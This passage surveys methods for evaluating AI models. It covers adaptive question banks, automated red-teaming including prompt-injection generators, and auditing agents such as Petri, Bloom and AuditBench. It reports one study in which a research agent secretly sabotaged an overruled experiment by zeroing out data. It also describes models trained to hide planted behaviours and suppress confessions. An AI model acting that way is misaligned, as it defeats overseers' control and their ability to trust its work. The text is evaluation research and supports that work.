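A less favorable result comes from *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026), which studied a company's repeated tests of one product, a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run of the agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. She and Lin calibrated on 287 runs from the first four weeks, then tried to predict the pass rates of 287 later runs from a subset of the questions. As one alternative to adaptive testing, they built a fixed set by sorting the questions by difficulty, cutting the list into equal slices and taking the middle question of each slice. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

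| Questions asked | Random sample | Fixed set across difficulties | Adaptive test, one scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The adaptive test was no better than random sampling until it had asked about 100 questions, which is the range where an evaluator most needs help. This is probably because it rated each run on a single scale. When She and Lin modeled each run as having several abilities, the adaptive test beat random sampling at every length, with an error of 1.97 points at 100 questions and 1.03 at 200. But 200 questions are 38.5% of the benchmark, so the saving is far smaller than on the public leaderboards. A bank of 519 questions has less redundancy than one of 5,600, and successive versions of one agent differ less from each other than a leaderboard's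 models do.

She and Lin still put the fixed set into use. Their system runs questions in parallel, which an adaptive test can't do because it needs each answer before choosing the next question. A fixed set also lets developers see which questions' results changed between versions. It needed little upkeep, since calibrating on 14 runs from a single day gave almost the same error at 200 questions as calibrating on four weeks of runs.

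### Why the raw score misleads

An adaptive test estimates θ, but people usually want a rate, such as how often the model fails. They can't get it by counting failures among the questions asked. Suppose a bank has 1,000 questions, and the target model passes 95% of the time on 600 of them and 50% of the time on the other 400. Its true pass rate is 77%, but the Fisher rule draws almost entirely on the 400, so the raw score comes out near 50%. Most models would get a similar raw score, because the rule selects questions that each model passes about half the time. A model that misbehaves in 5% of a bank's situations could misbehave in half of those an adaptive test selects.

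She and Lin correct for this by using the fitted logistic model to predict the chance of a pass on every question they didn't ask, then averaging those predictions with the observed results. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the logistic model fits, and the procedure has no step for detecting a bad fit.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, remove that dependence with a method called Factorized Active Querying. A statistical model fitted to earlier results predicts the chance p that the new model will succeed on each question. The program then draws the next question at random, with a known probability q for each question in the bank. Each answer gives one estimate of the overall success rate:

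estimate = (average prediction over the bank) + (z − p) / (N · q),

where z is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and N is the number of questions in the bank. The final figure is the average of these estimates.

For example, a bank might contain 1,000 questions with an average predicted success rate of 70%. The program draws a question with a predicted success rate of 60%, which had a 0.002 probability of being drawn, twice what it would have under uniform sampling. A success gives an estimate of 0.70 + 0.4/2 = 0.90, and a failure gives 0.70 − 0.6/2 = 0.40. Dividing by 2 corrects for the question's doubled chance of being drawn. Questions with a higher probability are drawn more often but given less weight each time, so the second term equals, on average, the average difference between the actual results and the predictions across the bank. If the predictions are poor, the estimate is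 still unbiased, but the confidence interval is wider.

The repair works only if every question has some chance of selection, which rules out always taking the most informative one. Wu and colleagues reserve 5% of the probability by default for uniform sampling. They also show that if the true success rate p of each question were known, the ideal weights would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A question with a 50% success rate would then come up only 1.7 times as often as one with a 10% or 90% rate. Early in the test, their program favours questions that help identify what kind of model is being tested.

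The test covered about 2,200 newer models, with 2,200 older ones as history. With complete histories, the intervals were as narrow as those from uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, whether the models were weak or strong, older or newer. On a benchmark with no history, where the program had to use another benchmark's, the advantage shrank to 1.32 times at best.

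However, the interval describes the model's score on the bank. It applies to real users only if the evaluator draws the bank from the reference distribution or weights the questions to match that distribution.

### Gaps between groups and pockets of failure

An auditor may care less about the overall rate than about a difference, for instance whether a model judges texts about one group of people less accurately than texts about another. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the gap in ranking accuracy between two groups. For a classifier of hateful comments, ranking accuracy is the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

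The method trains two small language models to reproduce all the scores the target has given so far, while trying to make the gap as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other. The target's true gap should lie between these two. The auditor then sends the target the texts on which the small models disagree most, retrains both models on the answers, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

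In the first trial, the researchers flipped training labels to give the target classifier a large gap of about 0.14. To get within 0.02 of the true gap, the method needed 144 queries on average, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. The number for random sampling varied a lot between runs (its 95% interval ran from 1,268 to 7,652), but even the lower end was more than six times the top of the method's interval. With a tolerance of 0.05, the method needed 80 queries and random sampling needed 452.

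The second trial is closer to a real audit. The target, GPT-4.1-mini, inferred people's occupations from short biographies, and the researchers had not planted the gap between men and women. The method reached a tolerance of 0.02 in 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for random sampling. The advantage was much smaller at 0.05 (148 queries against 212), but that comparison means little because the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who sent no queries and reported "no gap" would have been within 0.05. For the first 100 queries or so, the method did worse than random sampling. Its ranges also contained the truth less often than in the first trial, because the small models imitated the target poorly, and Hartmann and colleagues warn against reading the ranges as guarantees. The method also needs a correct label and a group for every text, and the repeated retraining takes a lot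 of computing time.

Estimating an average score and finding failures call for different queries, but one statistical model can be used for both. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for every input, along with an uncertainty. Each result also updates the predictions for related inputs. The method estimates which inputs are related from whether earlier models succeeded or failed on them together, or from similarity in meaning when no such record exists.

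To estimate the average, the program picks the input that will most reduce the uncertainty of the average. That reduction depends on which inputs have been tested, not on how the target scored, so the evaluator can choose all the inputs beforehand and run them in parallel. To find failures, the program looks for inputs whose predicted severity, plus a multiple of the uncertainty, reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the multiple is 2. An input with a predicted severity of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05 reaches only 0.7, so the program drops it. An input with a predicted severity of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.3 reaches 1.0, so the program keeps it, because the prediction is too uncertain to rule out a failure.

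Huang and colleagues report that they needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to get within 1% of the true score, often between 1 and 27 inputs in all. Such small numbers are possible only when the earlier models are a good guide to the new one. The program therefore groups models by how they behaved on other benchmarks, learns only from the target's own group, and gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three members. Evaluators looking for unfamiliar dispositions should expect to meet that refusal often. (The program can also write new test inputs, which is a different kind of search from choosing within a bank.)

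### From ability to disposition

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ability or accuracy. Before using the same tools on a disposition, an evaluator has to check that a single number can describe it. For example, one flattering model might praise 80% of professors' essays and 20% of other people's, while another praises 80% of essays by users who mention hard work and 20% of the rest. If a bank has equal numbers of essays from professors and from hard workers, both models praise half of them. If the calibration sample contains equal numbers of each model, the two kinds of question get the same difficulty and the two models get the same θ. The scale then predicts 50% praise on every question, every question counts as highly informative under the Fisher rule, and the final report doesn't show how the models differ.

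Real banks show the same weakness. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they put all six benchmarks on one scale than when they gave each its own scale. Kaplan found something similar for dispositions. In a preliminary run on seven dimensions of alignment, training on harmful medical advice changed the overall score by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, but the rate at which the model turned down extra resources or influence fell by about 18 points. Kaplan wrote new questions for that dimension to check this, and the rate still fell by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17.

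Adding scales requires more calibration data. Li and colleagues checked how well published item response models fit the data they were estimated from, and found a very poor fit for one that estimated up to 15 traits from 395 AI models. If no leaderboard tracks a disposition, the evaluator would also have to run the earlier models to get this data. One narrow scale per suspected disposition is a more realistic aim.

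The logistic curve always rises with θ, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues showed that a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. The evaluator should therefore score, for example, whether the model took the risk rather than whether it chose well. The formula for the standard error is also valid only if answers are independent once θ is known. In Kaplan's data, the correlation among paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. An adaptive test that picked several paraphrases of one good question could understate the standard error by a factor of 1.7.

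The evidence is more encouraging on whether calibrated questions work for new models, at least for measuring ability. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other developers. The adaptive test kept a correlation of 0.76 with the true ranking, while the fixed set of discriminating questions fell to 0.63. On a truthfulness benchmark, the fixed set put the three models in nearly reverse order. Li and colleagues also report that their estimates of question difficulty carry over "reasonably well" to new families and newer models. The fixed set from She and Lin worked on five other agents without recalibration, though they did not try this with the adaptive test.

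The transfer fails at the extremes of difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all questions that no earlier model could answer get the same maximum difficulty, so the scale can't distinguish between models stronger than the calibration group. In safety testing, the problem is more likely to be with questions that nearly every model passes. Li and colleagues discard questions that more than 95% of models pass because they provide little information about ability. The same rule would discard a request that 97% of models refuse, although the 3% that comply may be the ones an evaluator most wants to find.

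A model's settings also affect its answers. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen model gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest about 95% of the time when it reasoned first and about 83% of the time when it didn't. It is therefore safest to treat one model at two settings as two separate models.

Kaplan's instrument is a fixed bank of 30 questions on self-interest, 30 on accepting human oversight and 35 harmful requests. It is meant to detect whether a model has drifted after a modification. A fixed set suits this purpose because each answer can be compared with the answer to the same question before the change. For each model, Kaplan first compared two independent samples of its answers. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about what chance would produce. The smallest drift that the questions would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard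 errors. On self-interest, that was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. The AI judge contributed little of the noise, so a better judge would hardly help. Halving the detectable drift would take four times as many questions.

The 3-point figure looks like the best of these partly because of a ceiling effect. A rate near 95% varies little from sample to sample, but it also changes little when the underlying tendency changes. A downward shift of one unit on the logistic scale lowers a 95% rate by 7.5 points and a 50% rate by 23. The Fisher information per answer is 0.0475 at 95% and 0.25 at 50%, so the evaluator needs about five times as many answers at 95% to estimate the tendency equally well. Finer grading didn't solve this problem. When Kaplan had a second judge rate replies from 1 to 7, 97% of the replies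 from the model trained on correct advice scored a 7. Kaplan advises writing questions on which the unmodified model starts away from both ends of the scale.

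## Searching for new prompts that bring out a behaviour

A question bank helps only if somebody has already written questions about the behaviour. An unfamiliar behaviour may have no bank, so the evaluator has to search for prompts that bring it out. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. In automated red-teaming, software, usually another language model, does the searching.

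### The loop and its objectives

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) sets out the loop that much later work follows. A generator writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer shows the behaviour. The judge can be a trained classifier, a language model with a rubric, or a few lines of code that look for a pattern such as a social security number. The evaluator can keep the prompts that worked or use the judge's verdicts to train the generator.

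Perez and colleagues searched for questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. An untrained generator wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word.

That generator's objective was the probability of the behaviour, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Another possible objective is novelty, which rewards prompts that differ from earlier ones. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added exploration strategies of this kind to the method from Perez and colleagues to get more varied test cases. The evaluator can also draw up categories of misbehaviour and require successes in each.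 Without categories, a generator judged by a general safety classifier may elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can detect a dozen other problems.

A generator can also favour prompts whose outcome is uncertain. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, fit a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that ProEval uses, to the results so far. Scores run from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counts as offensive. The program sends the prompt with the highest expected improvement,

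EI(x) = E[max(s(x) − s*, 0)],

where s(x) is the unknown score and s* is a reference value that never rises above 0. A penalty for similarity to prompts that have already worked also enters the score. Leave that penalty aside and suppose s* is 0. One prompt has a predicted score of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has a predicted score of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first looks closer to success, but it has only a 2% chance of crossing zero, compared with 23% for the second. The second prompt's expected improvement is more than a hundred times higher.

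With a limit of 20,000 queries, one version of this method found over three times as many failures as the alternatives on one pool of prompts. Expected improvement differs from expected information gain, because a prompt that is almost certain to succeed has a very high expected improvement even though the evaluator would learn almost nothing from the model's answer.

### Why rewarding success alone narrows the search

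Suppose how often another hypothetical flattering model praises mediocre essays depends on how the user presents the request. A generator starts by writing four kinds of request equally often. After each round, the evaluator trains the generator on the prompts that led to praise, so each kind's share grows in proportion to its success rate.

| Kind of request | Rate of praise | Share at the start | Share after 5 rounds | Share after 10 rounds |
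|---|---|---|---|---|
| User claims to be a professor | 80% | 25% | 79% | 95% |
| User mentions hard work | 60% | 25% | 19% | 5% |
| User sounds anxious | 40% | 25% | 2% | 0.1% |
| No cue | 20% | 25% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

The generator's overall success rate climbs from 50% to 75% and then 79%, but the evaluator is now asking almost the same question every time. A hundred requests from professors give the rate of praise with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and a second hundred only reduces that to 2.8. Using the second hundred for requests with no cue would have measured a rate the evaluator knows very little about and needs in order to tell whether the professorship matters.

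Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs. The generator was rewarded only for success, and the target model trained between rounds on the attacks that had worked. Tava had the generator write eight prompts for each of 26 behaviours, converted them into vectors with a text encoder, and measured diversity as the average distance between prompts for the same behaviour. After 12 rounds, diversity was 61% to 63% of its value before training. Meanwhile, the share of behaviours that the first prompt brought out in the original target rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. One family of strategies grew from 14% of the successful prompts early in training to 63% at the end.

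In two of the runs, the spread first rose well above its starting value, so an early check would have missed the problem. Part of the later fall may reflect longer prompts, since the encoder places longer texts closer together. Among prompts of similar length, the spread was 68% to 72% of its original value. Tava also had no comparison run with a different reward, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding success alone caused the narrowing. Even so, anyone running such a search should track the variety of successful prompts as well as their number.

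### Investigator agents

Bayes' rule offers a principled way to decide how varied the prompts should be. The evaluator can ask which prompts probably came before a given behaviour, which is the posterior distribution

P(x | y) ∝ P(x) · P(y | x),

where x is the prompt and y is the behaviour. In the example, equal priors give the four kinds of request posterior shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If real traffic were instead 2% professors, 8% hard workers, 10% anxious users and 80% users with no cue, then 61% of all the praise would go to requests with no cue and only 6% to professors. A generator that sampled from this posterior would show the evaluator how flattery typically arises, as well as where it is most likely.

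Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a language model to do this approximately. The investigator receives a description of a desired response and writes one prompt meant to produce it. (The auditing agents in the next section hold longer conversations.) One investigator serves many desired responses, so the evaluator doesn't need a new search for each. Its objective is

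E[log P(y | x)] + β₁ · H(investigator) − β₂ · H(investigator, target).

The first term rewards prompts that make the response likely. The second is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which rewards variety. The third is a cross-entropy that penalises text to which the target model assigns low probability, and so discourages gibberish. If β₁ and β₂ both equal 1, the optimal investigator samples exactly from the posterior, with the target model's distribution over text as the prior.

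Training has three stages.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Li and colleagues give the target model ordinary prompts, record its responses, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. Getting a response to a prompt is easy, while finding a prompt for a response is hard, so this produces cheap training data for the hard direction. In one experiment they used a million pairs.
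2. **Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** The investigator writes several prompts for each desired response. Li and colleagues compare them in pairs and train it to prefer the one that makes the response more likely. Some runs then collapse onto a trivial solution, in which the prompt contains the desired text and asks the target to repeat it.
3. **Frank-Wolfe rounds.** They repeat the second stage with a changed reward, log P(y | x) − λ · log Q(x | y), where Q is the mixture of investigators from earlier rounds and λ = β₁ − β₂. They then add the new investigator to the mixture.

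The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, replaces the difficult part of an objective with a linear approximation at the current solution, solves the easier problem, and blends the result into the current solution. Here the difficult part is the entropy term, and its approximation acts as a penalty on prompts that are already likely under the mixture.

For example, suppose λ is 0.5. A familiar prompt brings out the response half the time, and the mixture would generate it with a probability of one in a thousand. An unfamiliar prompt works only 10% of the time, but its probability under the mixture is one in a million. The familiar prompt scores ln 0.5 − 0.5 · ln 0.001, or about 2.8, and the unfamiliar one scores about 4.6. The next round therefore moves towards the new kind of prompt, even though it works less often.

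The first test used 4,096 passages that Llama-3.1 8B had written in response to known prompts. The scores are log probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| First round (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second round | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
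| Third round | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Fourth round | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO's prompts scored best on average but varied the least. The combined investigator's prompts scored worse on average, but its best prompt scored highest, which matters more to an evaluator who can try several and keep one. On 50 harmful requests, both methods succeeded 98% of the time with the best of 25 prompts, so success rates alone would not have distinguished them, but the combined investigator's entropy was about seven times as high.

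Later rounds added less when the goal was to make the model repeat common misconceptions. Supervised fine-tuning alone succeeded on 81.7% of these, and the full method on 85.2%. Pooling the prompts from three rounds raised this to 93%, but with 75 attempts per misconception instead of 25. Prompts found on the small Llama model worked much less well on models outside the Llama family. They worked for 98% of the harmful requests on a larger Llama model, but for no more than 28% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

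The trained investigators also don't closely match the true posterior. In the first test, β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ was 0.1. With these weights, if two prompts work equally well but one is a million times less plausible, the ideal investigator still writes it a tenth as often as the other. The prompts are therefore better evidence of what can bring out a response than of what usually does.

### Larger searches and unfamiliar goals

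OpenAI has applied the same loop on a much larger scale to prompt injections, inputs that get a model to follow instructions against the wishes of its developer or user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a generator trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. In each episode, the system picks a task, a target model, a goal for the generator, and the one place where the generator may insert text. The generator can test drafts on the target before submitting one. It gets no reward if automatic checks find that it changed something a real attacker couldn't control. Otherwise, the generator earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Both then train on the results.

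In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often got stuck on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many targets with different strengths, which rewarded the attacker for finding each one's weakness. In a test with nine fixed targets, successful attacks on one model did not always work on the others. Using many targets encourages diverse attacks without adding diversity to the reward, but an evaluator with access to only one model can't use this method.

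OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in training. Some of GPT-Red's advantage comes from being able to test drafts. An ordinary GPT-5.5 model roughly matched the humans when it couldn't test drafts and did much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

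Many evaluators need a prompt generator that works for goals it wasn't trained on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) start with a goal written in plain language. A large model turns it into specific examples, suggestions for presenting the request, and a rubric for judging the answer. They then use reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write prompts from these materials.

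The generator's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on goals from training. On new goals, the version that had done best in validation rose only from 21% to 29%, and another version reached 38%. The gap is partly due to a change in grading, since a language model graded the training goals and fixed detection programs graded the new ones. For some new goals the success rate was zero because the large model had altered the goal while elaborating it, so the generator's prompts were aimed at something the detector didn't check. Evaluators should compare the elaborated goal with the original before treating a zero as evidence that the behaviour is absent.

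After training, the successful prompts were on average slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. Padmakumar and colleagues tried adding a reward for diversity. This sometimes improved both diversity and success on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed.

### How instructions shape the findings

A person still has to tell the generator what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. They then rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three types of harm at three levels of detail. The same generator wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 versions and sent them to five target models, making 22,500 attempts.

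Instructions that included examples led to success 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm were less successful than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). Short and long instructions, at 18.0% and 19.2%, were both more successful than medium ones, at 14.9%. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five original instructions it came from, so another feature of those originals could explain those two differences.

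The researchers experimentally varied the type of harm and the level of detail, so the evidence on them is stronger. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy. For psychological harm, the success rate was lowest at the middle level of detail. The type of harm mattered nearly as much as the target model. A typical change in the type of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. Those shifts would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker or the target.

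The number of failures an evaluator finds depends on the instructions as well as the target, so a low count may partly reflect the instructions. Trying several versions of them takes little work compared with training a better generator. Feffer and colleagues also recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing the instructions' main features when the exact wording could help attackers.

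### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate is the percentage of the generator's own prompts that bring out the behaviour. In the flattery example, it rose from 50% to 79% in ten rounds, although the target model stayed the same. With the hypothetical traffic used earlier, that model would praise 26% of mediocre essays in ordinary use.

The number of attempts also affects the figure. A generator that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts has an 84% chance of at least one success in 25. In Tava's runs, the final generators brought out every behaviour within eight attempts, but only 58% to 81% of behaviours on the first attempt.

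Two searches of one model can give results that differ just as widely. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On harder sets of attacks that OpenAI had held out of training, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 failed on at least 11% but fewer than half. Neither result measures how often the model follows malicious instructions in actual use, because users mostly send it documents that nobody has tampered with.

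The successful examples may be unrepresentative too. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods for producing rare behaviours show what those behaviours look like when they arise naturally. For each of 20 fixed user prompts, they drew 50 million responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which gave them real examples of behaviours with probabilities as low as one in 100,000. They then checked whether each method's examples covered the range of the real ones, and whether they included responses the model would hardly ever write.

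No method used little compute and also produced examples like those from ordinary sampling. Adding a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on real examples caught up only after about a million, because someone first had to find the examples by ordinary sampling. In one task, where the behaviour was swearing while explaining an idiom, the real example was a rambling explanation containing a swear word. One system prompt produced an insult that ignored the question, and a method that altered the model's activations produced strings of nonsense containing the swear word. A judge that only checks for the word would count all three as successes.

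## Using an auditing agent that forms and tests its own hypotheses

An auditing agent is an AI agent that questions the target model over many turns, forms hypotheses about its dispositions, tests them and reports the ones that survive. Unlike automated red-teaming, which starts from a behaviour that somebody has already named, an auditing agent can start without one.

The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench follows a typical routine. It runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and its task is to identify a behaviour planted in the target. It can set the target's system prompt, send messages and continue the conversation, and most versions have one more tool. It records its observations and a ranked shortlist of hypotheses in a research log. It is meant to test each promising hypothesis with four kinds of query: one with the suspected trigger, one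 that changes a single detail, one with an unrelated value from the same category, and a neutral baseline. The agent then writes a file on each suspected behaviour, with quotations from the target, similar cases in which the behaviour didn't appear, and any remaining doubts. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it has to cut its list to ten predictions.

### Petri and Bloom

In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) call Petri the "de facto standard" for audits of this kind. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025. It uses three models: an auditor, the target and a judge. The evaluator writes a seed, a short description of a scenario. One seed in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* has the auditor play a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't know it. The auditor writes a system prompt and an opening message, in which the user has been awake for two days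 and wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada. The target replies, the auditor writes the next message in response, and so on. If the scenario needs tools, the auditor makes up their results.

The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and remember the abandoned branch, while the target has no record of it. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The two branches are a matched pair because they are identical up to the fork. However, the auditor tends to go back when the target has behaved well, so the finished audit shows what a persistent auditor can elicit, and its score doesn't measure how often the target misbehaves.

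When the conversation ends, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, and cites the messages behind each score. It also scores the audit itself, for example on whether the auditor ran a valid scenario or got stuck in a loop. An evaluator should read the audit scores first, because a low sycophancy score from a failed audit is not evidence of how the model behaves.

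Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that version 3.0 came out in May, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Version 3.0 splits the auditor and the target into components that users can modify separately, and an add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seeds, 38 judging dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns.

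Petri is for finding behaviours, and its companion tool, Bloom, is for measuring them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of one behaviour. An agent interprets the description, writes many scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour, and runs them with the target. A judge then scores each transcript. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model generates the seeds and a scoring rubric, then Petri's auditor runs the conversations and its judge scores them.

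To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten odd behaviours and compared them with the same models without those prompts. The elicitation rates were clearly different for every behaviour except self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed about as often. The best judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. When the researchers ran each scenario five times, scores varied most in scenarios with a middling average, the same pattern as the P(1 − P) term in Fisher information. The results also depended heavily on which model conducted the conversations. For a target that grows peppier as a conversation goes on, the gap from the unmodified model was one point with GPT-5 and about six with other models. Researchers can therefore use elicitation rates to compare targets under one fixed setup, but not to estimate how often real users would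 see the behaviour.

For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to try out scenarios they had thought up, read the transcripts by hand, and then ran the interesting scenarios 20 times per model to count how often each model misbehaved. In one scenario, a project lead has overruled an AI research agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by putting zeros in place of the data the experiment needed. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did. These rates are uncertain with only 20 runs per model. The 95% interval for 11 out of 20 is 34% to 74%, and a model with none could still have a true rate of 16%. The researchers had also refined the scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's zero may only mean that nobody had looked for a version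 in which it would interfere.

### AuditBench

A real audit can't show what the agent missed. AuditBench, which appeared in February 2026, solves this by testing agents on models that were each trained to have a known behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show one each. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

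The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. During the audit, a system prompt identified the target as PRISM-4.

After this training, models often admitted to the behaviour. In the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues got confessions on about 9% of prompts from models trained on demonstrations and 51% from those trained on documents. They therefore built a red-teaming program to extract confessions, had another model rewrite the answers without the admissions, and used the results to train the target in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO)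 also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and worked better, reducing the rates to about 1% and 2%. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

The researchers later found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the target's answer should have been, which taught some models to write the user's next turn. They corrected the data, retrained those models and reran every experiment. The results below come from the corrected models.

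The agent worked in 13 configurations, one with only plain chat and twelve that each added one tool. It ran 16 times per model in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits. An audit succeeds if any of the agent's ten predictions matches the planted behaviour. Because an audit can succeed with nine wrong predictions, the success rate doesn't measure how many reported patterns are false.

Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the target. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's reply. User persona sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second copy of Haiku writes a batch of 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Another tool gives the agent 50 transcripts from earlier Petri audits. The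 remaining five read or alter the target's activations. One of these, honesty steering, pushes the activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
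| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on how the target was trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning against confession and 82.6% of those with KTO. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies that it succeeded on about 31% of audits of models trained from demonstrations. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion has the target continue a document, and the targets on which it did best had learned their behaviour from documents, so part of its advantage may come from how the researchers made the test models. The effect of the activation tools also varied by target. On average they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the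 easiest group and lowered it by three to four points on models trained with KTO. It isn't known which group a model with a real hidden disposition would most resemble.

### Why batches of prompts did better

Many of the tools produced good evidence that the agent then failed to use. In two thirds of runs, agents that had the text completion tool never called it. When document-trained models had behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, agents with the plain version found those behaviours only about 15% of the time.

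Some agents used their tool but then pursued the wrong hypotheses. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the target about a third as many queries as the plain-chat agent did, and half of them used those queries to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which plain-chat agents almost never raised. Agents with the summaries identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the plain-chat agent, but they identified the model preoccupied with animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Other agents saw the right evidence but misread it, reporting sycophancy when the summaries described a target growing more and more enthusiastic.

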